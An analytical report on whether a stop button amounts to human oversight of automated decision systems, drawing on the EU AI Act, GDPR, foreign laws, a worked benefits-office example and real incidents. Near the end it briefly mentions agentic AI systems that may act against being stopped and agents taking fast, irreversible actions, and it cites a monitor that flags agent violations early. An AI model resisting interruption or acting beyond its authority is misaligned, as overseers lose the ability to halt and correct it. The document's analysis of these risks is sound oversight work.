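# Stopping an Automated AI System as a Form of Human Oversight

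## Fully automated systems, human oversight and the stop button

Human oversight of an AI system means that people supervise the system while it is in use and can step in when it goes wrong. Legislators rely on it as a safeguard wherever such systems affect people's income, health or liberty. In the most familiar form of oversight, an official or a doctor reads what the computer proposes and then decides. Many systems now work without that step. Software refuses a loan or deletes a post, and nobody looks at the case before the result takes effect. Often people can only halt the whole system. If nobody reviews individual decisions, does a person who can halt the system oversee it?

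Whether a stop button is enough for human oversight depends on how oversight is defined. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, says oversight exists when at least one person monitors the system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. A stop button only provides the ability to intervene. It doesn't show what the system is doing, and a person can press it without having evaluated any of its decisions. ISO, the international standards body, defines oversight more loosely as "human control and monitoring" in *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, a standard in the last steps before publication, but this definition also includes monitoring.

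The EDPS focuses on real-time oversight because it lets a person act before an output takes effect. With full automation, nobody can do this in an individual case unless the designers build in a delay.

### How closely a person is involved

A fully automated system is one whose outputs, such as decisions about loans, posts or claims, take effect without a person approving each one. The EDPS counts systems as automated decision-making whether they follow fixed rules or use machine learning. A system can be fully automated even if people maintain it, pay for it and answer complaints.

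If the person who signs off on an output accepts it mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS regards the process as equivalent to an automated one. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias.

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission described three models of human involvement in its ethics guidelines for AI, and most later writing on oversight uses its vocabulary. The lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło explains the models in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a commentary on the EU's AI law. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect, so the process is by definition not fully automated. With a human on the loop, a person watches an automated process and can step in. If that person does nothing, the decision goes through, whereas it would be blocked with a human in the loop.

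A human in command decides whether and how the system is used, without following each process. In Wojdyło's example, a system decides on employees' pay rises. The person in command does not review individual rises and checks only that the overall results keep to a defined level of parity. A system can be fully automated and still have a human in command or a human on the loop.

*In Principle* points out that a person "on the loop" may learn of an output before it has any effect, while it is taking effect, or only afterwards, and may follow every case or just a selection. Someone who sees each refusal an hour before the letter goes out can still prevent a wrong refusal, while someone who reads a sample of last month's refusals can only try to repair it. Both are on the loop, so the label alone is little guide to how much protection anyone gets.

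In its guide to human oversight, Spain's AI supervisory agency concedes that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable (AESIA, 2025). Under the guide's principle of compensation, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more demanding the checks and governance around it have to be.

### Interruption, override, throttling and withdrawal

People who write about oversight often conflate several powers. One is interruption, or stopping, which means halting all or part of a running system, whatever it is doing at the time. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls this "stop-the-line" authority, a term borrowed from factories. An operator who suspects a systemic fault, rather than a single odd result, can pause or halt the whole system, and the employer must not punish the operator for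 doing so.

An override is narrower than a stop because it rejects or reverses one output while the system keeps running. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person received. According to the EDPS, client advisers could override the result, at least on paper. An adviser who moved a job seeker into a different category changed that person's support, while the algorithm kept sorting everyone else as before.

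Throttling falls between these two. The system stays on, but someone limits its pace or reach. A bank that has begun to distrust its lending software might let it keep approving small loans and send the large ones to staff. Throttling is useful where a full stop would do damage, and it gives people time to find out whether anything is wrong.

Withdrawal, usually by the developer or a public authority, takes a system out of use or off the market. An operator can stop a system in seconds and restart it the next morning, whereas withdrawal is a formal measure that may reach every organisation using the product. For instance, if a recruitment tool endangers applicants' fundamental rights and breaks the AI Act, the national market surveillance authority can order it off the market under Article 79. In everyday usage, "withdrawal" covers two measures that the European Commission's *Article 3* page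 defines separately. In the Act's strict sense, "withdrawal" keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while "recall" takes it back from organisations that already have it, or disables it there.

A draft European technical standard on human oversight also separates some of these powers. The German standards body's edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has separate requirements for disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and bringing the system to a safe state, but no separate heading for throttling.

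### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the general law on AI that the EU adopted in 2024, is the most detailed legal text on the subject. It applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category covering certain sensitive uses and certain products. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse.

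Paragraph 4 spells out what that means for the overseer, the person assigned to watch the system and, if need be, stop it. According to the consolidated wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must reach its user in a form that enables the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
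- (b) stay aware of automation bias, especially where the system only informs or advises a human decision-maker;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, with whatever tools and methods are available for that;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or else disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

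Point (e), the last of the five, covers both stopping the system and a broader power to "intervene", which seems wide enough to include throttling. Points (a) to (c) concern the overseer's knowledge and judgment, and point (d) concerns particular situations and outputs. AESIA reads (e) as a further specification added to (d), and holds that the two determine the level of human oversight. The wording does not present the stop button as a replacement for the other four abilities, although lawyers disagree about how much of each a given system needs.

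A "safe state" is one in which the halted system causes no further harm, including harm from the halt itself. This can be hard to achieve with a smart insulin pump, one of the example systems in the AESIA guide, because switching it off prevents further wrong doses but also deprives the patient of insulin they need. Cutting the power therefore does not always count as a stop under Article 14. Somebody has to work out beforehand what the system should do once it has halted, and what people should do in its place.

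That work falls first on the provider, the Act's word for the body that develops a system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The provider may build oversight measures into the system where that is technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. A stop can therefore be a control on a screen or a written procedure that staff follow.

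Deployers must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. One body can be both provider and deployer, as when a ministry develops its own software. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains that a deployer can also become a provider by putting its name on somebody else's high-risk system or by substantially modifying it.

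None of this is binding yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, which fall under the EU laws in Annex I. The Annex III rules were originally due on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that legislators postponed the rules because the technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities.

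Systems in service before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must eventually comply even without such a change, and Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives their deadline as August 2030.

### A benefits office with one button

In an invented example of how a stop button works, a benefits office buys a system from a software company and lets it decide 2,000 claims a day. The system grants or refuses each claim, and the payment or refusal letter goes out without human review. On a normal day 2% of the decisions, or 40, are wrong. Some claimants get less than the law entitles them to, or nothing, and others get too much. One official can press a stop button, after which the system issues no further decisions until somebody restarts it.

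Such an office would do without reviewers because careful checks would require too many staff. If each check took ten minutes, 2,000 claims would need about 333 hours of work, or some 42 officials doing nothing else for an eight-hour day. The single official cannot keep up by reading faster, because over the same eight hours a decision comes roughly every 14 seconds.

The system would be high-risk. Statewatch's *High-risk systems under the AI Act* reproduces the wording of Annex III, which includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Draft European Commission guidelines exclude some peripheral tools, such as software that only directs an application to the right case handler. Data Protection Report notes that human involvement does not affect the classification, so the office could not avoid it by hiring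 reviewers. The software company is the provider and the office is the deployer. If the system enters service after 2 December 2027, Article 14 applies to it from the first day.

The official in the invented office has only a stop button at first, but real designs could provide much more. The EDPS suggests that an automated welfare system should recognise unclear cases, such as a claim where the income records conflict with the declared income, and hand them to a person. The AESIA guide describes a fictional aid system in which officials receive plain-language information about how accurate the predictions are and whether similar families get similar results.

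It is not even clear which of the three models she fits. If she can see running figures on a screen, such as the number of refusals per hour, she is on the loop. If she knows only that the system is switched on, she is closer to a human in command, but she fully fits that model only if she also has a say in whether the office uses the system at all. She cannot override any decision in either case, because no individual claim reaches her.

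To decide whether she oversees the system, we need to answer three separate questions. What does pressing the button prevent, given that some wrong decisions have already gone out by then? What does it leave unaddressed, including the 40 errors on an ordinary day, when she has no reason to press it? And if she cannot supply what is missing, could the office that employs her, the company that built the system, or the authority that can order it off the market?

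## Whether the law accepts a stop button as human oversight

Article 14 lets most high-risk systems act without anyone approving their outputs, but its wording seems to require that an overseer have more than a stop button. No court has had to rule on this, because the high-risk rules do not apply before December 2027. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties that could back up promises of human oversight, says that until then only contracts can settle whether the human fallback is real.

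The article has two competing readings. On the minimal reading, a stop button can be enough oversight for a fully automated system. On the fuller reading, the overseer must also be able to follow what the system does, judge its outputs and deal with particular cases.

### The minimal reading

A software company that wanted to defend a bare stop button could argue as follows:

1. The provider must enable the overseer's five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate" (paragraph 4), so some systems can do without some of them.
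2. Oversight measures must match the system's "level of autonomy" (paragraph 3), so a system built to run alone calls for oversight that mostly leaves it alone.
3. People have to verify individual results only in remote biometric identification (paragraph 5), so full automation is lawful elsewhere.
4. For a system that decides 2,000 benefit claims a day, the fitting measure is therefore the power to switch it off.

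The words "as appropriate and proportionate" allow some flexibility in how the measures are applied. In his commentary for In Principle, Wojdyło reads "proportionate" as referring to how intense a measure must be, and "appropriate" as referring to how well it suits the kind of system. An overseer might check a low-risk system only at intervals, for instance. But he warns against using the phrase to drop any of the listed measures, and he thinks any adjustment must still meet their objectives by providing real human oversight, a way to halt the system, and a way to prevent or reverse its undesirable effects. A stop button halts the system and prevents later errors, but it doesn't reverse effects that have already occurred. The phrase also applies equally to all five measures, so if it allowed a provider to leave out monitoring, it could also allow a provider to leave out the stop. It therefore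 gives no reason to treat the stop as the one measure that is always required.

The reference to the "level of autonomy" works against the company. Paragraph 3 requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so oversight should become stricter as risk and autonomy rise. Wojdyło suggests that systems with far-reaching autonomy and significant effects could require constant monitoring in real time. A company that removes every reviewer has itself raised the system's autonomy and can hardly cite that autonomy as a reason for less oversight. The method of oversight may change, with an official watching the refusal rate because nobody can read a decision every 14 seconds.

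Paragraph 5 provides a better argument. It covers systems such as software that identifies people in a crowd by comparing their faces with a database. The organisation using the software may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. However, EU or national lawmakers can lift the requirement for two separate checks in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

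Wojdyło finds no general duty to keep a human in the loop, because a special rule for biometric matches would be largely unnecessary if a person had to approve each result from every high-risk system. His only other example of a system that needs a human in the loop is software that assesses the risk of someone committing a crime, which Article 5(1)(d) permits only in support of a human assessment.

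So the company is right that a benefits system may issue decisions without anybody's approval, but that does not mean the person watching it needs only a stop button. Paragraph 5 requires the double check "in addition" to the ordinary oversight measures, and every other high-risk system still needs those measures.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, reach a similar position by asking what a person's contribution does to the output. They compare a human in the loop to a gate, which every decision must pass, and a human on the loop to a switch. On their account, overseeing a process always means acting as a switch. Someone who must click "approve" on every claim is part of the process, and clicking does not make them its overseer. Baum and Laux propose general categories rather than an interpretation of the Act's terms, but these categories fit a law that demands oversight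 while allowing full automation.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* summarizes Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override, though not necessarily be present. The invented benefits office fails even this requirement because its official cannot override a single refusal.

The company's strongest argument relies on point (e) alone, which covers intervening in or stopping the system. Wojdyło thinks a human on the loop would satisfy it, and he does not rule out that a human in command would too. Point (e) may be meant only to correct faulty operation for the future. If so, an overseer would not need to follow individual decisions, but would still need to know the system's general method, parameters and trends. A button alone gives the official none of that knowledge, though a screen showing daily refusal rates might give her enough.

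### The fuller reading

Paragraph 1 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and much depends on what that word adds. The legal scholar Melanie Fink examined it in a May 2026 commentary chapter on Article 14. According to *Human in the loop*, Leiden University's summary of her work, she groups the Act's requirements under three markers: the overseer's authority, their understanding of the system, and their working environment.

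The benefits official has authority, at least over the button. Nothing in the design helps her comprehend the system, and her environment depends on whether the office gives her time and information. Fink also observes that people use "human in the loop" for very different jobs, including one where the person can only press stop, and that each job requires different things of the person doing it.

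Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone "systematically prepared" and in a position to monitor operations consciously and intervene if necessary, so as to reduce AI-related risks substantially. By their definitions, the benefits official is on the loop because she can interrupt the process, but she would also need preparation and something to monitor to be an overseer.

"Effectively" is a weak legal test because nobody has fixed how effective oversight must be. Baum and Laux concede that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods that range from checklists to empirical tests of whether oversight works. A system might pass a checklist because it has a stop button, while an experiment with planted errors would show whether anyone used the button in time.

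The word can also be read to require much more. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that providers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, must let people set limits in advance. This conclusion depends on the assumption that reacting to events is not effective enough.

Points (a) to (d) are more definite. Point (a) concerns understanding and monitoring the system, which make as much sense under full automation as elsewhere, and a stop button alone enables neither. Point (b), on automation bias, supports the fuller reading less, because it mainly concerns systems that advise a human decision-maker. Point (c) concerns interpreting the output, which requires some way of seeing it.

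Point (d) has caused the most difficulty. It mentions both deciding not to use the system "in any particular situation" and setting aside or reversing its output. Wojdyło treats these as alternatives, because requiring both would prevent providers from offering any high-risk system whose outputs are irreversible. He thinks that would rule out many systems in critical infrastructure and medicine. On this reading, where people can reverse an output, they may intervene afterwards and only in selected cases, such as those that the person affected has challenged. He adds that good practice would include periodically checking a sample of other results.

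If an output can't be undone, someone must be able to review each case before it takes effect. Wojdyło gives the example of a system that monitors several thousand students taking an exam at once and can remove anyone it flags for cheating. A student removed by mistake loses the exam for good, so the overseer must learn of each removal beforehand and have enough time to examine it.

A wrong refusal of benefits may be reversible, since the office can pay the arrears. Even then, Wojdyło's more lenient standard requires that somebody be able to reopen the refusals that claimants dispute, and the official with the stop button can't. If a claimant loses a home while waiting for the money, the arrears don't restore it, and the stricter standard seems right.

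The company's one good reply on point (d) is that a "particular situation" might be broader than a single claim. If the tax office sent faulty income data one morning and the official stopped the system for the day, she would have decided not to use it in that situation. This reading seems fair, but it covers only faults that affect many claims at once and that somebody has told her about.

The fuller reading also relies on recital 73, part of the Act's preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals create no duties of their own. Under recital 73, the system should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that it cannot override and should respond to its human operator. It should also, where appropriate, guide and inform overseers so that they can decide "if, when and how to intervene". This supports the fuller reading because overseers need information to decide when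 to stop a system. But the words "where appropriate" weaken that support, and Wojdyło infers from them that legislators did not mean to require these functions in every high-risk system.

The text as a whole favours requiring an overseer who can understand what the system is doing, but not requiring a person to approve each decision. A benefits system could therefore operate without reviewers, provided that someone can follow its behaviour and someone can correct individual results.

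### Whether the deployer has to oversee at all

Article 14 binds the provider, so a software company could meet it in full by selling the benefits office a system with good monitoring screens, even if the office never used them. The fuller reading helps claimants only if the office has a duty to use those screens.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions (paragraph 1) and to assign oversight to qualified people (paragraph 2). Paragraph 3 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the measures the provider has indicated. Wojdyło points out that none of these paragraphs explicitly requires a person to oversee the system while it runs, and he calls the omission an essential defect of the Act. Read literally, paragraph 2 might mean only that an overseer, if there is one, must be qualified. On that reading, the office could leave the system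 unwatched without breaking the law.

Wojdyło rejects that conclusion. Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures, so a deployer who follows the instructions has to apply those measures. Article 27 requires certain deployers, including public bodies, to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and describe how they implement oversight, which suggests that they must have some. He also cites recital 66, which describes the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, as necessary to mitigate risks effectively.

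*Judges-in-the-loop?*, an article on courts that use decision-support systems, states without reservation that institutions deploying high-risk systems must ensure that competent people oversee them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), however, identifies only one explicit obligation, that the people who carry out the oversight must be competent.

The case for a duty seems stronger, particularly since Article 26(5) separately obliges deployers to monitor the system's operation. The duty's content is less certain because the provider writes the instructions. Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, examined who had to oversee what, and when, under the Commission's original proposal. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a study of the legal power to halt AI systems, quotes Enqvist's view that the Act "vests much trust in providers".

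The benefits office shows how that trust could fail. If the instructions mention only a stop button, an office that appoints one official to press it has arguably followed them. Paragraph 2 still requires her to be trained, but it is unclear what training could teach her to look for if the system shows her nothing. The fault would then lie mainly with the software company. An authority has some means of finding this fault, because Annex IV requires the company, as provider, to include in its technical documentation an assessment of the oversight measures needed under Article 14.

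### The Spanish guide and the missing standard

Spain's agency, AESIA, goes further than the wording of Article 14. It usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even when there are many decisions. It advises against a human on the loop, meaning someone who intervenes after an automated action, because damage to fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. AESIA's guide requires every system, whatever its level of autonomy, to have a mechanism for immediate deactivation, and it mentions a continuity plan for restoring the service afterwards. Because the stop is always required, having one does not reduce the human involvement that AESIA expects.

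In the guide's fictional aid system, which closely resembles the invented benefits office, an official has to validate the amount for each family. The comparison is not exact, because the guide's system only proposes amounts and the agency notes that the task does not require an immediate decision. The guide also leaves the level of autonomy to the deployer, who should document that choice and the accompanying oversight procedure. The guide is not legally binding, but a Spanish benefits office that relies on a lone official with a stop button falls well short of what its own supervisory agency recommends.

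A European standard could narrow the dispute. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The relevant standard, prEN 18229-1 on logging, transparency and human oversight, is still a draft. AESIA described it as under development in December 2025, and the 2026 German edition is also of the draft. The draft covers override and reversal as well as stopping, so it fits the fuller reading better. But standards bodies can still change it, and nobody can rely on it for the legal presumption until the Commission cites the final text.

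The Commission could settle some of this in the guidelines that Article 96 of the Act requires it to write on applying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. Its draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems do not cover human oversight. Wojdyło urged the authorities to publish interpretations before the oversight duties take effect, and the postponement to December 2027 has given them more time.

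### Human intervention in the single case

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, decisions to which the person has explicitly consented, and decisions authorised by EU or national law. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the outcome. In the third, the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards. The benefits office would probably need a law of this third kind, because few claimants choose freely whether to deal with it.

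The EU's Court of Justice read Article 22 broadly in the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (Case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. The Court held that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. A bank therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign the final letter.

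Pressing a stop button is not this kind of human intervention. If the official halts the system on Tuesday, a claimant refused on Monday is still refused and still needs somebody to look at the file. Both laws apply, so the office could have an excellent stop procedure under the AI Act and still violate the GDPR.

Baum and Laux think that Article 14 may nonetheless protect people better than Article 22 because it requires oversight to be effective. The wording of Article 22 seems to require a person somewhere in the decision process, so an official who approves everything unread could appear to satisfy it. This is a fair criticism of the wording, although the EDPS already treats such rubber-stamping as equivalent to automation.

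Under the AI Act, individuals can also demand an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions (Article 86) and complain to a market surveillance authority, which only has to take the complaint into account (Article 85). Neither article entitles them to have a person decide the case again. A Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027 comes closer, since it lets someone who suffers an adverse decision request human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

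Perez defends individual remedies for people who contest a decision about a loan or a grade. He argues that they want someone to reconsider that decision and don't need the whole model to stop. Stopping a system makes sense when it errs systematically. On this view, an override and a stop address different failures, and a law that provides only one leaves the other failure without a remedy.

### Stopping in other countries' laws

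Few laws outside the EU require that anyone be able to stop an AI system. Perez surveyed forty governance instruments, mostly from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found a binding stop requirement in seven. He counted powers to order a halt, duties to carry one out, and duties to build in the capacity for one. The proportion is not very informative, since thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots and another nine are technical standards or corporate frameworks. Of the seven, four suspend a service, cut off illegal content, end a customer's licence or order a company to end a violation, and only three provide a way to stop a system in operation.

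| Law | Who can stop the system or demand a stop | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The overseer can interrupt it; the deployer must suspend its use | When the overseer sees a need; when the deployer has reason to consider it a risk |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown | To prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
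| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall it; state agencies can require suspension or recall | After a serious incident |

In the EU, no public authority can use the stop that Article 14 of the AI Act requires. An authority can have a system disabled through a recall order, but that power comes from the market surveillance rules and takes days or weeks to use. The Act does not define a "safe state" or explain how to reach one. It also sets no standard of evidence for pressing the button, so the benefits official would have to decide for herself whether a sudden rise in refusals justified a stop.

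The Korean law leaves open who is in charge. Any agency head may request a shutdown from a developer, provider or user, who must comply unless there is good cause not to. Perez doubts that power spread this widely could work in a real emergency. The minister responsible can only recommend that companies build in a shutdown function, so an agency might request a shutdown that the system cannot perform. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, requires providers of high-impact AI to assign human oversight but does not require that the overseer be able to stop the system.

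Perez judges that Vietnam allocates responsibility more completely than any other country in the survey. However, its ordinary rule applies only after a serious incident. A transitional rule lets the state step in earlier for systems that were already running when the law came into force, if it determines that they pose a risk of serious harm.

None of the three laws specifies the order of steps in a shutdown, what the shutdown must preserve, who may restart the system, or what evidence they need to do so. If the benefits official stopped the system, for example, Article 14 would not specify whether she, her director or the software company could restart it.

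## What stopping a running system prevents

A stop prevents only harm that has not happened yet, so its value depends on how fast the system causes harm and how long people take to halt it.

### How delay adds up

The time before a stop has three parts. Detection time runs from the start of a fault until somebody recognises it. Decision time runs from that moment until somebody orders a stop, and halting time from the order until the system's outputs no longer take effect. If a fault causes harm at a steady rate, then:

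Harm before the stop = rate of harm × (detection time + decision time + halting time)

Suppose a software update introduces a fault that raises the share of wrong decisions by the invented benefits office's system from 2% to 5%. Out of 2,000 claims a day, 100 now go wrong instead of 40, an increase of 60. The office takes 30 days to notice, since 60 bad letters among 2,000 are easy to miss. Managers take another 5 days to agree on a stop, and the stop takes one more day to take effect because that day's letters have already gone to the printer. Over those 36 days, the fault affects 60 × 36 = 2,160 people.

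| Improvement | Days until the halt is complete | People affected | People spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 2,160 | 0 |
| The button works instantly | 35 | 2,100 | 60 |
| Managers decide in 1 day instead of 5 | 32 | 1,920 | 240 |
| Staff notice in 15 days instead of 30 | 21 | 1,260 | 900 |

Each day cut from any stage spares 60 people, so the office gains most by shortening the longest stage. A better stop button can cut only one of the 36 days, while regular checks on a sample of decisions might cut many more.

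The formula applies only if the fault does the same harm every day. If the fault gets worse, later days do more harm than early ones. A fault that causes two extra errors on the first day, four on the second, six on the third and so on will have caused 1,332 after 36 days but only 342 after 18, so halving the delay prevents about three quarters of the errors.

Even a stop button that works at once does little good if nobody presses it. In February 2026 an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, caught a man's clothing and tightened it around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and that he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman that July, somebody used the stop button within about two minutes. Two accidents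 cannot prove that the campaign made the difference, but the delay in February was clearly in pressing the button rather than in the escalator's response to it.

Stopping the faulty benefits system also delays the decisions it would have got right. A one-day halt spares 60 people a wrong decision but makes 1,900 others wait a day longer for a correct one, including people who need the payment for their rent. The halt is therefore worthwhile if a wrong decision is more than about 32 times as bad as a day's delay, which seems likely for a refusal that takes months to put right.

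A longer halt is harder to justify because the waits accumulate. In a ten-day halt, people who would have had a correct decision on the first day wait ten days, those from the second day wait nine, and so on. Even if the office clears the whole backlog on the day it restarts, these people wait a total of 104,500 days. The halt prevents 600 wrong decisions, which works out to about 174 days of other people's waiting for each wrong decision prevented, compared with 32 in the one-day halt.

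This assumes that somebody repairs the fault before restarting the system. Otherwise the system will still get the claims on hold wrong, and the stop only delays the harm. Aviation regulators deal with this by attaching conditions to the restart. As Perez describes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two fatal crashes, and set no date for its return. It lifted the ban in November 2020 but required specified corrections to each aircraft before it could fly again.

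### When the system works faster than people

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that ran for about 45 minutes. The best account is in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm.

Knight had eight servers that split up customers' orders and sent them to the stock exchanges. A technician copied new code to seven of them and missed the eighth, which still contained a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. The new type of order switched that function on. The function had originally stopped trading when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed shares and did not retest the function. The eighth server therefore kept trading after customers' orders were complete. It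 made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or nearly 1,500 a second.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute while the fault ran. Senior staff saw unusually large positions building up as soon as the market opened, so detection was not the main problem. They could not tell where the positions came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. The technology team searched for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which then developed the same fault.

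Knight had no procedure for stopping its order system when it behaved abnormally. The SEC concluded that the technical staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. A rule to disconnect first and look for the cause afterwards would probably have prevented most of the loss. The firm had an even better chance to prevent losses before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that named the obsolete function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them.

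Even a well-prepared person would have been slow compared with an automatic limit. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. The positions grew to about $6.65 billion, at an average pace that would have passed the limit in less than a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

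People have to control a system this fast mostly in advance, by choosing the limit and deciding what happens when the system reaches it. The benefits office has more time because its system makes 60 extra errors a day. An official who thinks for an hour before stopping it allows only a few more wrong decisions than an automatic stop would. Her five-day wait for the managers allows far more, which is a reason to let her pause the system while they investigate.

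### Whether anyone can undo the harm

After the halt, the office still has to find the 2,160 people the fault affected. The system made 72,000 decisions in those 36 days, and checking them all at ten minutes each would take 12,000 hours. If the records show which claims passed through the faulty part of the software, staff can check only those. A stop procedure that erases the records, or overwrites them with an older version, makes the repair much harder.

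Stopping a system and repairing the harm it caused may also fall to different bodies. Australia's "robodebt" system sent people automated demands to repay benefits. The government had already stopped raising debts by the disputed method when a court set aside one of the debts in 2019. The halt protected people who had not yet received a demand, but the woman who brought the case also needed the court's order.

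Holding decisions before they take effect can make more of them reversible. If the benefits office held every decision for seven days, the official could recall the last week's decisions when she stopped the system. That would spare 420 of the 2,160 people, but every correct payment would come a week late. Holding only the refusals would avoid most of those delays, but it wouldn't help people whom the system had granted too little.

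When nobody can undo the harm, people have to stop the system on a warning, before any damage occurs. Perez gives the example of an AI agent that sells off an investor's portfolio faster than the investor can read the confirmations. Reversing the trades would be slow, costly and incomplete.

Some warnings come early enough. Perez cites a 2026 study by Dhodapkar and Pishori, whose simple monitor flagged about 95% of an agent's violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. But an agent may take several steps in a few seconds, so such a warning is mostly useful to software that can pause the agent automatically and then call a person.

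### Bringing the system to a safe state

Halting a system can itself injure people. Perez distinguishes four paradigms of interruption by what makes the stop difficult. The simple stop, as on an escalator, is generally safe. A process plant, such as a refinery, needs a sequenced shutdown. A railway needs a networked stop, because halting one train affects the others. In the fourth, agentic AI, different organisations control different parts of the system, and the system may act against the stop.

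An escalator that stops abruptly can throw people off balance, so some escalators slow down gradually for ordinary stops. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, makes a similar distinction. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, which suits a machine that is harmless without power. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control before cutting the power, which suits a machine that needs power to brake or put down a load.

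In a process plant, running equipment keeps heat, pressure and reactive chemicals under control. If an operator suddenly cuts the power or closes the wrong valve, a reaction may run away, pressure may burst a vessel, or toxic gas may escape. Engineers therefore plan the order in which parts must shut down. Operators respond to the first alarms. If a measurement such as pressure still crosses a set threshold, an automatic system closes valves and brings the plant to a defined safe state. Relief valves and physical containment are the backup if that fails. In many plants, a loss of power or signal also moves the process towards the safe state, so the shutdown does not depend on the equipment that has failed.

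On the London Underground, a passenger alarm applies the brakes only while the train is at a platform. Between stations the driver decides where to stop, since passengers can leave more safely at the next platform than in a tunnel. But passengers need to know that someone has received the alarm. At Holland Park station in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. When they saw no response and could not open the doors, about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

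A safe state also has to last. In July 2013 an engineer parked a freight train loaded with crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes supplied by a running locomotive. That locomotive caught fire during the night, and firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. This was a reasonable response to the fire, but it cut off the air supply to the brakes. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

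#### The Cruise robotaxi

A manoeuvre designed to make a vehicle safe can also injure someone. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. At 1.83 seconds it started moving again to pull over, and it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) compiles this timeline from the reports of investigators hired by Cruise.

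According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software could respond to a collision either by pulling out of traffic or by staying where it was. It wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and pulled over. Cruise later reported that the investigators had also found a mapping error: the car did not detect that it was already in the outermost lane, the lane it was heading for.

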